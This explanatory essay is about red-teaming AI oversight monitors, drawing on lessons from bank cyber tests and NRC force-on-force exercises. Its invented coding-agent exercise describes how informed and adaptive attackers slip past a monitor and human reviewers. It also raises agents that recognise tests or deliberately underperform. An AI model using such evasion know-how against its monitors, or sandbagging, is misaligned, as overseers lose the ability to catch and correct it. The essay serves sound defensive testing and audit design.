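Hielkema and Kleijmeer describe an early worry that banks would avoid a "daring" test if its findings could lead their supervisor to act immediately. The Dutch central bank therefore kept its test team separate from its supervisors, who saw a summary and the repair plan. Hielkema and Kleijmeer believe this built trust, but both worked for the central bank, so their view is not independent.

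Britain has a similar scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments and lists poorly tuned monitoring among the weaknesses testers exploited. It also advises firms to check that each fix works in operation, because installing a fix doesn't prove it reduced the risk.

### Mock attacks on US nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests guards at US nuclear plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to reach equipment that protects the reactor. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, each plant has had one every three years since the programme was redesigned in 2004.

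The attackers represent the "design basis threat", an official description of the adversary that plants must be able to stop, including its numbers, training, weapons and tactics. Writing this down beforehand settles part of the question of whether the testers are unrealistically good, which airport officials argued about only after failing a test.

Plants know the date in advance because they need a second set of guards to provide real security during the exercise. Controllers stand at the guard posts, enforce the safety rules and help decide who won each encounter. Staff who know the plan sign an agreement not to share it. Inspectors know how long each guard should take to respond to an alarm, so they can treat an unexpected response as a sign that something may be wrong.

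Critics have disputed the programme's independence for decades. Before September 2001, the attackers often included guards from the plant under test. For the redesigned programme, the industry's trade association hired a security company, Wackenhut, to supply a standing attack team. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so it was often testing its own guards.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) found that Wackenhut had taken reasonable precautions to keep its guard and attack teams separate. The heads of the two teams reported separately to the chief executive, about a third of the attackers came from other firms, and nobody attacked their home plant. But the precautions were voluntary, and nobody could guarantee complete separation. The NRC had handed out its test schedule earlier than necessary, and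 an industry employee may have passed on the date of one exercise. The investigators watched three exercises and found no sign that guards knew the scenarios, but that is too few to rule out leaks elsewhere.

In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian complained that some controllers were plant volunteers with no security experience. The industry, by contrast, worried that a standing attack team would become too skilled with practice and exceed the design basis threat.

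In February 2026, NRC staff proposed to stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". They argued in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset, and that simulations and pauses could distort the outcome. Staff also proposed letting plants write scenarios for NRC approval, and planned to evaluate an industry-designed score that would cap the scenarios' difficulty. They acknowledged that scenario quality might vary and that the public might see the tests as less independent.

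The commissioners went further in April. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plants will lead the exercises after 2028 while the NRC observes. The NRC will still choose the targets, and its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the agency will keep the power to approve scenarios. An NRC official argued that the scenarios would be more realistic because plants know their own facilities best. That argument strongly supports asking plants for information, but only weakly supports letting them run their own tests.

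Both industries have good reasons to avoid grading the defenders. People who fear a bad grade will argue for easier tests. An AI developer that wants to make a claim about its monitor still needs a test that could prove the claim wrong, so it should score the exercise against the claim and keep the results out of the reviewers' job evaluations.

### Setting up an exercise

The company, monitor and results in this example are invented. A company's coding agent handles 40,000 sessions a week. A monitor scores the agent's actions, and human reviewers read every session that it flags. The company wants to claim the following:

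*An adversary who knows how the monitor works and has one attempt will get past the monitor and its reviewers less than 20% of the time, while the monitor flags no more than 1% of harmless sessions.*

The system catches an attack only if a reviewer recognises it and stops the agent within an hour. Without a time limit, an alarm that someone read the next day would count as a success.

**Test items.** The exercise covers three kinds of harm: stealing passwords, disabling a safety check and deleting data. The passwords are fake and go to a server the company owns. The safety check protects an unused copy of a project, and the data are in a decoy database. All test sessions run in an environment that can't reach outside systems.

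The agent itself may be the adversary, so testers tell the agent's model to carry out the harmful task during ordinary work. The monitor must not see that instruction, or the test would measure how well it detects the instruction instead of the attack.

Only the four members of the control group know which sessions are tests. One leads the exercise, one keeps the sealed list of test sessions, and one can halt any session. The fourth receives the cases that reviewers escalate and takes over the planted ones without revealing that they were tests. If a real attack turns up, the group suspends the exercise.

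The testers plant 20 attacks a week in ordinary traffic. At the 1% limit, the monitor raises about 400 false alarms a week, so planted attacks make up less than 5% of the reviewers' queue. That is probably still a higher share of attacks than the reviewers normally see, which may make them slightly more alert. The reviewers know that tests happen but not when, and they keep their usual workload.

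The rules are fixed before the exercise starts. The company sets the alarm threshold using a month of past traffic and does not change it. Each round has 100 scored attempts. If the agent refuses or the software breaks before an attack begins, the testers replace that run and report how many runs they replaced.

The claim passes if no more than 13 of the 100 informed attacks get through. A monitor with a true evasion rate of 20% would pass less than 5% of the time, one with a rate of 15% about 35% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% about 88% of the time. So a company that expects a rate near 15% needs a larger test.

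### Three rounds and their results

Uninformed testers know only that a monitor exists, while a separate group of informed testers reads its instructions, its threshold and the list of actions it doesn't check. The company doesn't tell the informed testers which sessions it will pick at random for a full review, because it can draw a new selection if that one leaks.

Five pairs of adaptive testers each get the same documents, two weeks and 60 practice attempts. They practise on a private copy of the monitor, which keeps the 300 practice attacks out of the reviewers' queue. During practice, they see only the blocks and delays that a real agent would see. Each pair then makes 20 scored attempts against the live system.

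The company does not repair the monitor between rounds, because each round would then test a different monitor. If testers find a flaw too dangerous to leave unfixed, the company should fix it immediately and report which results came before the fix.

| Outcome of 100 attempts | Uninformed | Informed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor never received the action | 4 | 12 | 15 |
| Monitor scored it below the threshold | 9 | 21 | 38 |
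| Reviewer dismissed the alarm | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| Reviewer stopped the agent too late | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Caught in time | 75 | 48 | 30 |

The company could report the results like this:

- **Uninformed, one attempt:** 25 of 100 attacks got through, with a 95% range of 17% to 35%.
- **Informed, one attempt:** 52 of 100 got through, with a range of 42% to 62%. The claim failed.
- **Adaptive, after two weeks and up to 60 practice attempts:** the five pairs got 3, 11, 17, 19 and 20 of their 20 attacks through.
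- **Worst kind of harm in the informed round:** 26 of 30 deletions got through, compared with 12 of 40 password thefts and 14 of 30 attempts to disable the safety check.
- **False alarms:** the monitor flagged 1.0% of 600,000 ordinary sessions over 15 weeks.

Pooling the three rounds would give an evasion rate of 49%, but that figure, like the FAA's pooled score, would depend on the mix of tests.

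The adaptive result has no 95% range because each pair reused one approach, so its 20 attempts were not independent. The 70% average also does not show that one pair nearly always failed and another always succeeded.

The report should also say how easily an operator could have noticed the red team searching for an approach that worked. Suppose the most successful pair found its approach on its 34th practice attempt, after the monitor had blocked 21 of the first 33. An operator who could link the blocked attempts to one user might have stopped the pair before it succeeded.

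### Diagnosis, repair and retest

The outcome table shows that a better model would not have been enough. In the informed round, 52 attacks got through. The monitor underrated 21 of them and never received another 12, while reviewers dismissed 15 and were too slow with four. In response, the company revises the monitor's instructions and sends it more kinds of action. It also shows reviewers more of the session around each alarm and lets them pause the agent while they read.

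The control group can use a version of the banks' leg-up to test the reviewers on attacks that would otherwise never reach them. After the adaptive round, it takes 20 of the 38 attacks that scored below the threshold and puts them in the review queue as if the monitor had flagged them. Reviewers recognise only eight, so improving the monitor alone would stop fewer than half of these attacks. The company reports this result separately because the control group helped the attacks reach the reviewers.

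Testers and reviewers then replay the sessions together. A reviewer who dismissed an alarm may have missed the harmful command, or may have seen it and assumed a colleague had approved it. The first problem might call for a clearer display, and the second for an approval record that reviewers can check.

The company finds that the repaired monitor flags 1.6% of ordinary sessions, so it raises the threshold to bring the rate back to 1%. Without that adjustment, some of the improvement would come from raising more alarms. A fresh team then reads the repaired monitor's instructions and writes 100 new informed attacks without seeing the old ones.

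This time 18 of the 100 attacks get through, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 27%. The system has clearly improved, but the pass mark allows at most 13, so the company still can't claim an evasion rate below 20%. The company could make further repairs and test again with new cases, or make a weaker claim. It would be cheating to run another 100 attacks on the same monitor and keep the better result.

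The company also runs both sets of informed attacks through both versions of the monitor, without the reviewers:

| Attacks not flagged, of 100 | Old cases | Fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 33 | 31 |
| Repaired monitor | 1 | 11 |

The original monitor did about equally well on both sets, which suggests that the fresh team's attacks were about as hard to catch as the old ones. The repaired monitor missed far more of the fresh attacks than of the old ones. If the company had retested only with the old cases, it would have reported a nearly perfect monitor.

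The retest covers only informed attackers who get one attempt. The company would have to repeat the adaptive round with new pairs before saying whether the repairs helped against attackers who can practise.

### Internal and outside testers

Internal testers already know the system, can start quickly and don't have to take confidential documents off the premises. They are well suited to finding weaknesses before a formal exercise. But they may share the developers' assumptions and may hesitate to embarrass colleagues or a manager who decides their pay.

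TIBER-EU strongly encourages banks to use outside red teams, and EU rules forbid the most important banks from using their own staff. Other banks need the test manager's approval to use internal testers, and after two such tests in a row they must use outsiders for the next. The ECB also recommends that an experienced outsider join any internal team. One of its concerns is that internal testers know what the bank can detect, which changes the kind of attacker they represent. In the invented exercise, people with this kind of knowledge could serve as informed testers but not as uninformed ones.

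Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too. Wackenhut was outside the NRC and, at many sites, the plant's owner, but it had a commercial interest in how well its guards performed. The trade association could also end Wackenhut's contract with ten days' notice. A red team that also sells monitors, or depends on one developer for most of its income, would have a similar problem.

The invented company could sensibly have its own engineers explain the monitor and check that the test environment works, while outsiders run the adaptive round and the retest. Someone who reports to neither group should keep the sealed list and score the results. The contract should let the outside team publish the number of attempts, the exclusions and any disagreement with the company's conclusions, even if the attacks stay secret.

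### What guidance and audit rules require

AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes a five-principle, step-by-step plan for evaluating misuse safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. AISI's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The invented exercise could supply evidence for a safety case, but no conclusion in it could rely on the claim that failed.

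AISI's guidance doesn't legally require developers to run an exercise. It covers harmful users, so a developer testing a monitor would have to add checks for an agent that recognises the test or deliberately underperforms.

Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the White House accord of September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. A promise to hire an auditor doesn't establish whether the auditor will attack a monitor, or how much knowledge and time it will have to do so.

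Illinois has gone further with what the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A legal duty to audit doesn't in itself require a red-team exercise. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its written safety procedures without learning whether an informed adversary would get past its monitor.

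The EU's rules for large banks require a simulated attack on live systems. An auditor could apply the same idea to an AI company without running the attacks. The auditor could check that the company set its claim and pass mark in advance, choose some of the test cases, watch part of the exercise, and compare the published results with the sealed records.

### What an exercise costs

Reviewing is one of the less time-consuming parts of the exercise. Reviewers would read 221 planted alarms over the three rounds and the extra reviewer test, which would take about 22 hours at six minutes each. The five adaptive pairs would need 20 working weeks, not counting the time to build the environment, run the other rounds and make the repairs.

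Testing a working system can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. The ECB warns of system crashes and of lost or exposed data, and asks banks to check their backups before a test starts. Decoys reduce these risks for a coding agent, but a test session may still slow real work or trigger an automatic shutdown. Reviewers might also start to assume that any strange alarm is a test. The company should tell them to treat every alarm as real, and check that real cases don't wait longer during the exercise.

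The findings would be valuable to an attacker, especially before the repairs are finished. TIBER-EU treats its detailed reports as highly sensitive and allows redacted versions. The invented company could give engineers the full record of the weaknesses they must fix, and publish the rates, the search effort and the dates of repairs. Given the NRC's trouble with its schedule, the company should share even the dates only when someone needs them. It should also keep the exercise's transcripts out of the training data for future agents, or the agents may learn how to get past their own monitor.

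A monitor's overfitting to its red team is hard to notice because it looks like success. Engineers will fix the weaknesses the team finds, but a team that returns every year may keep finding the kinds it knows best. The company should occasionally bring in new testers and withhold some test cases from the engineers until the repairs are complete.
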